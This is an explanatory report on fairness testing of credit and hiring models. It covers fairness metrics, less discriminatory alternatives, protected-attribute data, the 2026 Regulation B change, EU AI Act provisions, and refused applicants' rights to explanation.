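Another reply is that organisations don't need exact equality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which allowing small differences left plenty of models that came close to equality on all the conflicting measures. If the lender accepts a PPV of 22 percent in group B and 20 percent in group A, with the same false negative rate in both, the false positive rates need to differ by only about 4 points (40 against 36 percent). But Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, which shows that the smaller the differences an organisation will accept, the closer its model must be to perfect prediction or the groups to equal default rates.

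The theorems also treat default rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal predictive value and equal error rates can both hold when people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule. The result seems more useful for designing penalties than for lending, where many borrowers default because they lose a job or fall ill.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the problem to any finite list of fairness measures. If the two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every test on the list and still fail another one. The theorem's definition of failure is very broad and includes differences that nobody would consider unfair. Still, it is a good reason not to certify a model as "fair" just because it passed five tests. The lender should choose its main measures by the harm they capture and record its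 reasons. For refusals, the false positive rate captures the loss to people who would have repaid. If the lender also sets interest rates by predicted risk, calibration matters more, because a risk score that is too high makes a borrower pay too much interest.

### Errors in what the model predicts

All these measures compare predictions with recorded outcomes, which may reflect unequal treatment of the groups. A well-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm predicted medical costs, which its users took as a stand-in for medical need. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients received lower scores. At the score where patients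 automatically qualified for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so comparing its predictions with actual costs would not have revealed this bias.

The researchers estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 percent. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company that October, and in 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring health care providers to look for discrimination in such tools.

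A lender's staff can influence who defaults on a loan, even though default seems a more objective outcome. Suppose 100 borrowers in each group fall behind, and staff grant payment holidays to 40 in group A and 20 in group B, which keeps them from defaulting. The records show 60 defaults in group A and 80 in group B. A model trained on these records will rate group B as riskier even though the same number of people in each group fell behind, and every measure in the table above will be calculated as if the 60 and the 80 were the true figures. The lender can look for this problem by comparing the groups at an earlier point, such as the first missed payment, and by checking who received help. An employer has a harder task if its model predicts managers' ratings, because the managers may have rated one group unfairly.

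### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Even with a sound target, the lender may be able to reduce the gap without losing much accuracy. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce equally accurate models with different gaps between groups. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains the legal idea behind looking for the model with the smaller gap, a "less discriminatory alternative" that would serve the firm's goals equally well with less disparate impact.

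The lender should first state how much performance it is willing to give up. For example, it might consider any candidate model whose AUC is at most 0.005 below the current model's and whose approved borrowers default at most 0.1 percentage points more often, or about five more defaults a month. It then trains 100 candidates with different starting points, training samples and sets of inputs, discards those outside these limits, and picks the one with the smallest gap.

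The last step is to test the chosen model on applications not used in the search. Suppose all 100 candidates really have a 15-point gap, and the lender measures each on a different random sample of 2,000 applicants. Chance will typically move each measurement by 2 or 3 points, so the best of the 100 will seem to have a gap of about 9 points. When the lender tests that model on new applications, the measured gap will return to about 15 points.

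Critics object that a search for less discriminatory models has no natural end, since the next model might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a rule for stopping. After each new model, the developer calculates an upper limit on the expected improvement from training one more, and stops when an improvement of that size would not justify the cost of training. In the simplest version, the limit is the smallest gap between groups found so far, multiplied by an upper bound on the chance that the next model will have a smaller one. If the smallest gap is 10 points, the limit at 95 percent confidence is about 1.1 points after 60 models and 0.3 points after 300.

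The researchers tested the rule on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The gap between groups often differed by about 20 percent between the most and least discriminatory models, but accuracy usually varied by less than 5 percent. After about 60 models, each additional model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. Following the rule generally meant training tens of models more than necessary. This added little cost, since training about 4 million models took roughly $165 of computing.

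A lender may gain less than Hays and colleagues did in their experiments, because each experiment used only 3,000 records and they expect models trained on larger datasets to differ less from one another. Their rule also covers only repeated runs of one fixed procedure, so a different set of inputs might still do better. It does not yet handle cases like the lender's, where outcomes are visible only for approved applicants. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses a mortgage example to argue that developers should also compare different families of model, such as regressions and boosted trees, before they fine-tune one.

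It is harder to decide how much accuracy a firm should give up. Under the Guidelines, employers should prefer the procedure with less adverse impact when two are "substantially equally valid". The Office of Legal Counsel now takes the stricter view that a plaintiff in an employment claim needs specific evidence that the alternative would be equally effective. Hays and colleagues found no consistent answer in the law. The lender should therefore decide how much accuracy it will give up before it sees the results, and keep a record of the candidate models it rejected.

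### Intersecting groups and small samples

A search that looks at one attribute at a time can leave a gap between smaller groups. Suppose the lender finds a version with these approval rates:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 48% of 3,000 | 60% of 3,000 | 54% |
| Group B | 63% of 2,000 | 45% of 2,000 | 54% |
| All | 54% | 54% | 54% |

The model passes separate checks by group and by sex, but the ratio between women and men in group B is 0.71. Kearns and colleagues showed in 2018 that auditing a few subgroups can miss unfairness in others, as Matsui Smola and Smola note.

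Checking every combination of five ethnic groups, two sexes and three age bands takes 30 tests a month, and some may cover only a few dozen applicants. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the tests will also produce one or two false alarms a month on average. The lender can treat a first alarm as a reason to look again the next month, and can choose in advance which combinations matter most.

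When a group is small, the Guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar uses of the same procedure elsewhere. The branch with 100 applicants a month would need nearly four months of data for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 60 and 45 percent. The lender should pool months only while the same version is in use, because an average over two versions may not describe either one. If a result is not statistically significant after one month, the lender should record it as "too few cases to tell", since it doesn't show that the groups fare equally.

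### Rechecking after drift or an update

The gap can widen even if the model doesn't change. If the share of group B's applicants with short credit files rises from 70 to 80 percent, the group's approval rate falls from 45 to 42 percent and the ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.70. The lender should therefore calculate approval rates by group every month and check calibration by group as repayment results arrive.

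An update can widen the gap too. Suppose a new version brings 300 new approvals and 200 new refusals, as version 4.3 did in the replay. If 250 of the new approvals but only 80 of the new refusals are in group A, its approval rate rises to 62.8 percent. Group B gets 50 new approvals and 120 new refusals, and its rate falls to 43.3 percent. The ratio drops to 0.69, although the model approves more applicants overall. In Hays and colleagues' tests, the gap varied considerably between otherwise similar models, so even routine retraining with the same inputs and settings can widen it. The lender should repeat the comparison for every new version and, if the gap has grown, search again for an alternative before approving that version.

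## Fairness law and the use of protected-attribute data

To compare approval rates for groups A and B, the lender has to know which applicants belong to each group. US lenders usually don't know this for personal loans, because Regulation B, the federal rule on credit discrimination, generally bars them from asking applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex. The main exceptions are mortgages, where lenders must ask, and self-tests of legal compliance, where applicants may decline to answer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rule, will also require many lenders to collect such data on small-business loans from 1 January 2028.

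In the EU, the GDPR puts ethnic origin, religion and health among its "special categories" of personal data, which organisations may use only with explicit consent or under another specific exemption. Sex and age are not on that list, so an EU lender can test for gaps between men and women or between age groups under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

### Testing, training and deciding

The legal risk depends on what the lender does with group data. In testing, analysts attach group labels to decisions the model has already made and compare the results, so no applicant is approved or refused because of the label. The data could still leak, and if the lender reported a large gap between groups but nobody acted on it, the report could be used against it in court.

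In training, developers use protected-attribute labels to shape the model or to choose between candidate models, as in the search for a less discriminatory alternative. The finished model doesn't use group membership as an input, but the lender chose it partly for its effect on groups. An applicant whom a rejected model would have approved could argue that this choice was disparate treatment.

The riskiest way to use the group label is in the decision itself. If the lender approved group B applicants with a predicted risk below 12 percent but required group A applicants to be below 10 percent, it would be treating people differently because of their group, even if it only meant to narrow the gap. Age is a partial exception, since US law lets lenders use it in a statistically sound credit score as long as it doesn't count against older applicants. Since July, for-profit lenders can no longer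 use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains.

### The change to US lending law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that now include race, sex, age and income from public assistance. From 1977, Regulation B also recognised an "effects test". Under this test, a neutral practice that harmed a protected group more than others could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well by less harmful means. The lender might have had to justify its use of credit file length under this test, since that input produces the gap between 60 and 45 percent.

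The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 21 July, removes the effects test and states that ECOA contains no such test. Disparate treatment remains unlawful, including the use of neutral criteria as proxies if the lender "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. Managers who chose file length because they wanted fewer borrowers from group B would still be breaking the law, but on the agency's reading, managers who chose it only because it predicts default would not, however large the gap between the groups.

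This is difficult to apply to machine learning, because training can produce a proxy that nobody designed. The word "applied" may matter here. If the lender's tests show that an input mainly identifies group B and adds little to the prediction, and the lender keeps it anyway, a court might infer intention from that choice. Some lenders may therefore conclude that it is safer not to run such tests.

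The CFPB bases its case mainly on ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under laws that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which bans acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. ECOA has no comparable phrase, and the Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, relied only on congressional reports. The agency also worries that lenders will balance their results by race to avoid lawsuits, which could raise constitutional problems, and that fear of liability discourages new models that might widen access to credit.

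Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, points out in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, words the Supreme Court had used in 1971 when it recognised disparate impact in employment. A 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. Opponents also argued that intent is very hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision.

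The critics' best precedent is probably the Supreme Court's 2015 housing decision, *Inclusive Communities*. It allowed disparate impact claims under a section on home loans that, like ECOA, doesn't mention effects. The CFPB replies that a nearby exemption for property appraisers would be pointless unless the section covered disparate impact, and that ECOA has no such exemption. The distinction is reasonable, but the Court said little to explain its reading of the section, so neither side can be confident.

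Judges will decide the question, because a 2024 Supreme Court ruling leaves the meaning of statutes to courts rather than agencies. In May 2026, two fair housing and community groups and two firms that analyse lending data for bias sued in a federal court in Washington to overturn the rule (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). They did not ask for a temporary block, so the rule remains in force, and written arguments are scheduled until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says standing may be an obstacle, because the plaintiffs must first show that the rule directly interferes with their core work.

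In a separate case, the US Chamber of Commerce urged the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit to hold that ECOA does not cover disparate-impact claims. The court upheld judgment for the lender in August, but the Chamber's summary, *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union*, mentions no ruling on disparate impact.

The lender therefore has good reason to keep testing. Applicants generally have five years to sue under ECOA, so a court could judge today's refusals when the rule is no longer in force. If the lender has no group data from 2026, it will struggle to defend its decisions from that year.

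### Where disparate impact claims remain

| Area | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Home loans | The Fair Housing Act allows the claims under the 2015 ruling. The US housing department proposed in January to repeal its own regulation on them, but that would not undo the ruling. |
| Employment | Federal law still allows the claims. A presidential order of April 2025 told agencies to stop using the theory in enforcement, but workers can sue for themselves. |
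| State law | Depends on the state. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may break state law, and Maryland wrote a similar rule into its housing law in May. |

The first row may cover more of the lender's business than the lender expects. NCLC notes that the Fair Housing Act also applies to loans to improve or maintain a home. A $15,000 personal loan for a new roof could be covered, so the lender should record what each loan is for and test home improvement and maintenance loans separately.

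### The Earnest settlement

A state can act without a federal agency, as Massachusetts did in 2025. It announced a settlement under which Earnest, a student loan company, would pay $2.5 million and change how it governs its models (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

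*Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement between the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office and Earnest, alleges that the company never tested its models for disparate impact. Until September 2017, one model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which counted against Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Another model learned to copy earlier decisions that the state considered arbitrary. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused anyone without at least a green card. Company policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met fair lending rules, but the officer never received a certificate.

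Earnest agreed to test its lending models every year and after certain events, such as a new model, an update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also keep an inventory that includes each model's test results, keep decision records for four years, and appoint an oversight team that staff can report concerns to without reprisal.

The new federal rule would make it harder for the state to claim today that the college variable violated ECOA. But the state brought its allegation about the missing tests under its own consumer protection law, which forbids unfair practices, and the rule doesn't change that law.

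### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies recruitment software to thousands of employers, alleging that its screening tools rejected him and others because of race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In 2024 the court allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that the ruling depended heavily on how much the software decided by itself. A vendor whose tool only sorts CVs by date would therefore be harder to sue.

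In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants over 40 pursue the age claim together, although they had applied for different jobs at companies that may have used the software differently (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Workday then argued that the federal age law lets employees but not job applicants bring disparate impact claims, a position that two appeals courts elsewhere have taken (HR Dive), but the judge disagreed. According to the timeline in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she also let the claims under California law proceed in June and refused Workday an early appeal on 6 July. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

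In the most important ruling for testing, the judge held on 1 June that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data. A vendor may therefore have test results that neither applicants nor customers can see. An employer that buys such a tool should either use the contract to require test results for its own applicants or run the tests itself.

Privilege can also help the lender if its lawyers commission a test to give legal advice. But if the lender later uses the test to show a court how careful it was, it may have to disclose the rest of the privileged work. It makes sense to keep the results of monthly tests as ordinary business records and reserve privilege for investigations of specific legal problems.

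### Article 4a of the EU AI Act

The European Union added Article 4a to the AI Act in July. It permits organisations to use special-category data to find and correct bias, on top of the GDPR's usual requirements. All six conditions must hold:

| Condition | What the lender would have to do |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | Try the test without ethnicity data first and keep the result |
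| (b) Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Replace names with codes and block export to other systems |
| (c) Strict, documented access for authorised people bound to confidentiality | Name the analysts and log every time they open the data |
| (d) No other party receives or accesses the data | Run the test in-house |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a deletion date before collecting anything |
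| (f) Records of why the processing was strictly necessary and other data would not do | Write the justification before the test |

Condition (e) is hard to reconcile with monthly monitoring. If the lender corrects a gap in March and deletes the labels, it can't use them to check whether the gap returns in June. It would need new data and a new reason why the data were strictly necessary.

The provider of a high-risk system may use the data as far as strictly necessary for the bias checks that Article 10 of the Act will require from December 2027. Article 4a already applies, so the provider can start preparing now. Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other systems, have a separate permission, which requires them to show that the processing is strictly necessary because of possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or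 lead to unlawful discrimination.

The Act states that this second permission creates no duty to look for bias. A hospital that buys a triage tool may test it on its own patients' ethnicity data, but Article 4a doesn't oblige it to. The hospital could still be liable under discrimination law for a bias it never looked for. Article 10 requires a bank that builds its own credit model to check it for bias.

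### Inferring race from surname and address

US lenders that cannot ask about race often estimate it. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census tables on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(*g* | *s*, *l*) = P(*g* | *s*) P(*l* | *g*) / Σ P(*h* | *s*) P(*l* | *h*)

Here *g* is a group, *s* the surname and *l* the neighbourhood. P(*g* | *s*) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, P(*l* | *g*) is the share of the group's members who live in that neighbourhood, and the sum runs over every group *h*. The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are independent within each group.

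Suppose 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 60 percent to group A. Suppose also that her neighbourhood is home to 6 of every 10,000 members of group B and 1 of every 10,000 members of group A. The probability that she belongs to group B is then (0.4 × 6) / (0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1), or 80 percent.

The estimate can be wrong because census tables describe everyone in an area, and loan applicants may not be typical of their neighbours. If members of group B in this applicant's neighbourhood apply for loans half as often as members of group A, the probability that she belongs to group B is only 67 percent.

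Even perfectly accurate probabilities of group membership can give the wrong gap in approval rates. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have an 80 percent chance of belonging to group B, and another 1,000 each have a 20 percent chance. If the lender approves 60 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B in both sets, it approves 480 people in the first set and 570 in the second. Assigning everyone to their likelier group gives approval rates of 57 percent for group A and 48 percent for group B, a gap of 9 points instead of 15. Weighting each person by probability gives 55.2 and 49.8 percent, a gap of 5.4 points. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's is then 0.90, so a model with a true ratio of 0.75 would pass the four-fifths screen.

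Assigning people to their likelier group can also overstate the gap. If the lender approves 40 percent of the first set and 60 percent of the second, regardless of group, the true gap is 12 points, but this method gives 20. Weighting gives the right answer. The lender can't tell which case it is in without some applicants whose group it knows, so it should collect self-reports from a sample and use them to check the estimates.

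Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep using such estimates to test their compliance. The CFPB declined, saying that the answer would be too detailed for a regulation. Its refusal does not ban the practice, but a lender should use the estimates only for testing and take legal advice. In the EU, inferring special-category data instead of collecting it does not avoid Article 4a, because the EU's highest court held in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals such data can receive the same protection.

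### Self-reports and outside testers

Asking people their ethnicity is more accurate than inferring it from census tables, but many will not tell a company that is about to make a decision about them. Asking after the decision can distort the comparison between groups. Suppose the lender does this, and 60 percent of approved applicants reply but only 30 percent of refused ones. Among those who answer, the approval rate is 75 percent in group A and 62 percent in group B, a ratio of 0.83, while the ratio among all applicants is 0.75. The lender should ask before the decision, on a separate form that underwriters and the model never receive, and compare the approval rates of people who answered with those of people who didn't.

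A trusted third party can keep applicants' answers about protected attributes away from the lender. The lender sends it application codes and decisions, and the third party matches them to group data it collected itself and returns only totals. This makes misuse in lending decisions much less likely, and applicants may answer more freely. The data won't be more accurate, though, if the third party also relies on surnames to infer group membership. Totals can also expose individuals. If a branch had three applicants from group B and the lender refused all three, anyone who knew one of them would know that person had been refused. The third party should therefore withhold figures for groups of fewer than, say, 20 people.

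For special-category data in the EU, condition (d) may rule out this arrangement. The wording doesn't settle whether a contractor working only on the lender's instructions counts as another "party", so self-reports held by a small internal team are the safer choice for such data. In the United States, self-reports combined with an outside tester probably give the best mix of accuracy and separation, if the lender can afford both.

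### A review procedure

The lender can use the same steps in either place:

| Step | Who acts | What they see | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise the test | Legal and privacy officers | No applicant data | Purpose, legal basis, groups, measures and deletion date |
| Obtain the group data | Two analysts outside the credit analytics team, or the third party | Group labels and application codes | Source, response rate, estimated error and every access |
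| Run the test | The same analysts | Labels, scores and decisions | Model version, period, rates and numbers of people |
| Check the work | A validator | Code and group totals | Objections and any reruns |
| Decide | The model risk committee | Group totals and tested alternatives | Decision, reasons, dissent and deadline |
| Delete the labels | The privacy officer | The access log | Date and confirmation |

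Developers and underwriters see only the totals. If developers need protected-attribute labels to search for a less discriminatory model, they are using the labels in training, and the legal department should authorise that separately. The analysts can often avoid sharing labels by scoring the developers' candidate models themselves and returning a single figure for the gap between groups for each model.

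The head of consumer lending should explain the business case to the committee but not vote on it, because stricter limits could reduce the department's sales. The committee can keep the model, order a change, restrict its use or suspend it. Earnest's list of events is a good basis for deciding when to run a full review in addition to the monthly check.

If the committee keeps file length despite the 15-point gap, it should record how much worse the model predicts default without that input, whether the input works equally well in both groups, and which alternatives the analysts tested, such as rent payment history for people with short files. If the committee adopts rent history, it should record that the lender considers this history for every applicant and that it improves the prediction. The lender would then have a reason for the change that doesn't depend on anyone's group.

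## What must be explained to the person affected

A lender's fairness review looks at groups of applicants, but a refused applicant wants to know about her own case. She can't point out a mistake until she knows what counted against her.

The applicant disputes her October 2025 refusal because, she says, a debt of $640 a month on her credit file belongs to somebody else. Suppose the lender had instead refused her on 5 January 2027 with the same figures: income of $4,100 a month, debts of $1,890, two missed payments in the past year and a predicted risk of 11.3 percent. Suppose also that an underwriter looked at the case and left the refusal in place. The lender's obligations to her depend on where she lives and, under several of the laws, on how much the underwriter actually did.

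| Law | When it applies | What she can get | Deadline | Main exceptions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal credit law | Any refusal of credit | The specific principal reasons, and details of the credit bureau whose file the lender used | 30 days from a complete application | The lender may wait for her to ask for the reasons | Lawsuit; dispute with the bureau |
| GDPR (EU) | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | On request, how the lender used her data | One month, extendable by two | Trade secrets and other people's data, if an authority or court agrees | Human review; complaint, lawsuit, compensation |
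| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Decisions that rely on a high-risk system in Annex III | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated | Critical infrastructure; cases where other EU law gives the same right | Complaint to the national authority |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Decisions from 1 January 2027 that a model materially influences | The decision, the model's role, and how to learn more and use her rights | 30 days from the decision | Trade secrets; fraud prevention | Correction and human review; only the attorney general can enforce |
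| California's rules | From 1 January 2027, decisions without real human involvement | Notice beforehand; on request, how the system reached its output | 45 days, extendable by 45 | Smaller businesses; data under federal financial privacy law | Opt-out or human appeal; state enforcement |

### The reasons a US lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B entitle a credit applicant to an adverse action notice, which gives the lender's reasons for refusing credit or worsening its terms. The lender must notify her of a refusal within 30 days of receiving her complete application. It can give the reasons then, or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, it must answer within 30 days.

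The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for its decision. Under Regulation B, it can't just say that she did not meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The official interpretations published with the regulation say that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't omit a principal reason because an applicant would not see its connection with repayment. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, and more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A notice that named her debts relative to her income and her recent missed payments would probably be enough. If the lender breaks these rules, she can sue for her losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

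A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, may help her more. Because the lender relied on a credit bureau's file, it must name the bureau, disclose any credit score it used, and tell her that she can get a free copy of the file and dispute errors in it. She can find the $640 debt in that copy. If she disputes it, the bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, but neither law requires the lender to reopen her application after the bureau corrects the file. The same Act applies to employers that buy background reports, and they must give a job applicant a copy of the report before rejecting the applicant based on it.

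The CFPB explained in two circulars how the ECOA rules apply to machine learning. In 2022 it wrote that a lender cannot excuse vague reasons by saying its algorithm is too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that a lender cannot tick the nearest reason on the regulation's sample form if the real reason is something else. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

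The withdrawal mainly affects enforcement. NCLC (2025) explains that the CFPB withdrew 67 documents at once because it objected to issuing guidance outside formal regulations, and that it did not criticise any particular interpretation. The statutes, Regulation B and the official interpretations stayed as they were, and a court can still find a withdrawn circular's reasoning persuasive. NCLC writes for lawyers who represent consumers, but its reading of these two circulars looks right, since the duty to give specific and accurate reasons never depended on them. The July 2026 rule on disparate impact did not change that duty either. However, the CFPB said it would not prioritise action against companies that depart from guidance under review, so a refused applicant may have to rely on her own lawyer or her state.

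### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

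The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A woman whom a lender had refused asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and the agency gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weights secret. The ruling rejected the argument, made by companies that sell scores, that these rules did not apply to them because their customers made the decisions. Under that argument, only the lender would have owed her an explanation, and it could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

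The Court set no percentage for "strongly", so whether the word applies depends on what happens in practice. If the lender's underwriters uphold 3,990 of the model's 4,000 refusals a month and spend a minute on each, the lender would find it difficult to argue that they, and not the model, decide who gets a loan. The vendor that supplies the income estimate could also owe an explanation if a low estimate usually determines the outcome.

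In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. The change would make automated lending easier to justify, but it would not remove the right to an explanation. The lender should check the proposal's status before relying on the new wording.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In February 2025, the Court of Justice addressed what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had broken the GDPR by giving her neither meaningful information about the logic of the assessment nor a sufficient reason for withholding it. The court that had to enforce this ruling did not know what information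 the company should hand over, so it asked the Court of Justice.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Regulation B would not require this, but the lender could tell its applicant in one sentence that with monthly debts of $1,250 instead of $1,890, her predicted risk would have been 7.9 percent and it would have approved the loan. She would then know that the lender had counted the disputed $640 and had refused the loan because of it.

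Giving the applicant the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm alone is neither concise nor intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The lender's model has 212 inputs. If it adds up the outputs of several hundred decision trees, a printout would fill a thick file, and she would have to work through all of it with her own data to learn how the debt affected the decision. The algorithm also does not show which of her figures the lender used.

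Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that wants to withhold information for this reason must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. A country may not have a rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The lender should therefore prepare a plain explanation for the applicant and a technical file for an official who asks for more. The plain explanation rarely needs to reveal the model's weights, so the conflict should come up less often than companies suggest.

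### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

If the underwriter really made the decision, the refusal was not solely automated, and the applicant loses the GDPR right to an explanation of the logic. Article 86 of the AI Act fills much of that gap because it also covers decisions in which a person relied on a system's output. It applies to the high-risk uses in Annex III other than critical infrastructure, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank that uses a vendor's credit model has to answer her itself, so it needs a contract that requires the vendor to help.

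Article 86 took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because it lies outside the chapter on high-risk systems that the July 2026 amendment postponed. But the right depends on whether a system is high-risk, and the rules that decide this for Annex III do not apply until 2 December 2027, so the right probably has no practical effect before then. The exemption for older systems may delay it further. If the lender keeps using a model from 2026 without significant design changes, an applicant refused in 2028 may still have no claim under Article 86.

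### Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189

Colorado's new law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. Under the law, a system "materially influences" such a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The lender's model clearly does so even when an underwriter makes the final decision. The law does not cover a language model that only summarises bank statements for human review, but it may cover one that labels an applicant "high risk".

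The lender must first tell applicants that it uses a machine learning model. It can do this with a prominent public notice on its website. If the outcome is adverse, the lender has 30 days to send the applicant a plain description of the decision and the model's role in it. It must also explain how applicants can use their rights and find out more, including the model's name, version, developer and sources of personal data. A materially worse price counts as an adverse outcome if it is likely to restrict access to the loan.

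A federal adverse action notice can also serve as the Colorado notice only if it meets Colorado's requirements. The lender will probably have to add a short statement that it used a model, with instructions for the next steps. Timing should not be a problem, because the federal 30 days start with the complete application and Colorado's 30 days start with the later decision.

She may then ask for instructions on correcting wrong data, and for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". She can correct facts but not predictions or scores, so the lender would have to deal with the wrong debt, but she couldn't demand that it lower the 11.3 percent figure just because she considers herself reliable. The lender may withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so. She cannot sue under this law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*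 (2026) explains that only the attorney general can enforce it, and that until 2030 a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, if a fix is possible.

The statute leaves the detail to regulations. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require the notice to give the principal reasons specifically. Like Regulation B, it rejects "internal standards or policies" as a reason. If a score was a principal reason, the company would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. In one example, a landlord charged a tenant a double deposit because software rated her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100.

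This would be a large change for employers and landlords, who have never had to give the kind of reasons that lenders give. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* warns that an employer would not comply if it could not explain why a tool produced an adverse result. If the vendor can't supply the reasons, the employer can't use the tool for these decisions. The CFPB took the same position on credit in a 2022 circular, which has since been withdrawn.

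### Colorado's unfinished rules and the xAI lawsuit

Colorado's attorney general has to adopt the regulations by 1 January 2027. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, but it had apparently not issued a final version by early December. Companies may therefore get the final text only days before they have to comply with it.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that tech and banking groups asked for more time to comply. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, requests at least twelve months. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that the promise is not binding.

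Crenshaw's most substantial objection is to the October draft's presumption that a model materially influenced a decision about a person if the decision-maker saw the model's output and the decision was consistent with it. The presumption would also apply to a careful underwriter who independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate model. This objection is fair up to a point, because a good underwriter and a good model should agree on most cases. But a company can rebut the presumption, for example with evidence from the time of the decision that the underwriter reviewed substantial information independently. Without the presumption, the state would have to prove that the model influenced the underwriter's thinking.

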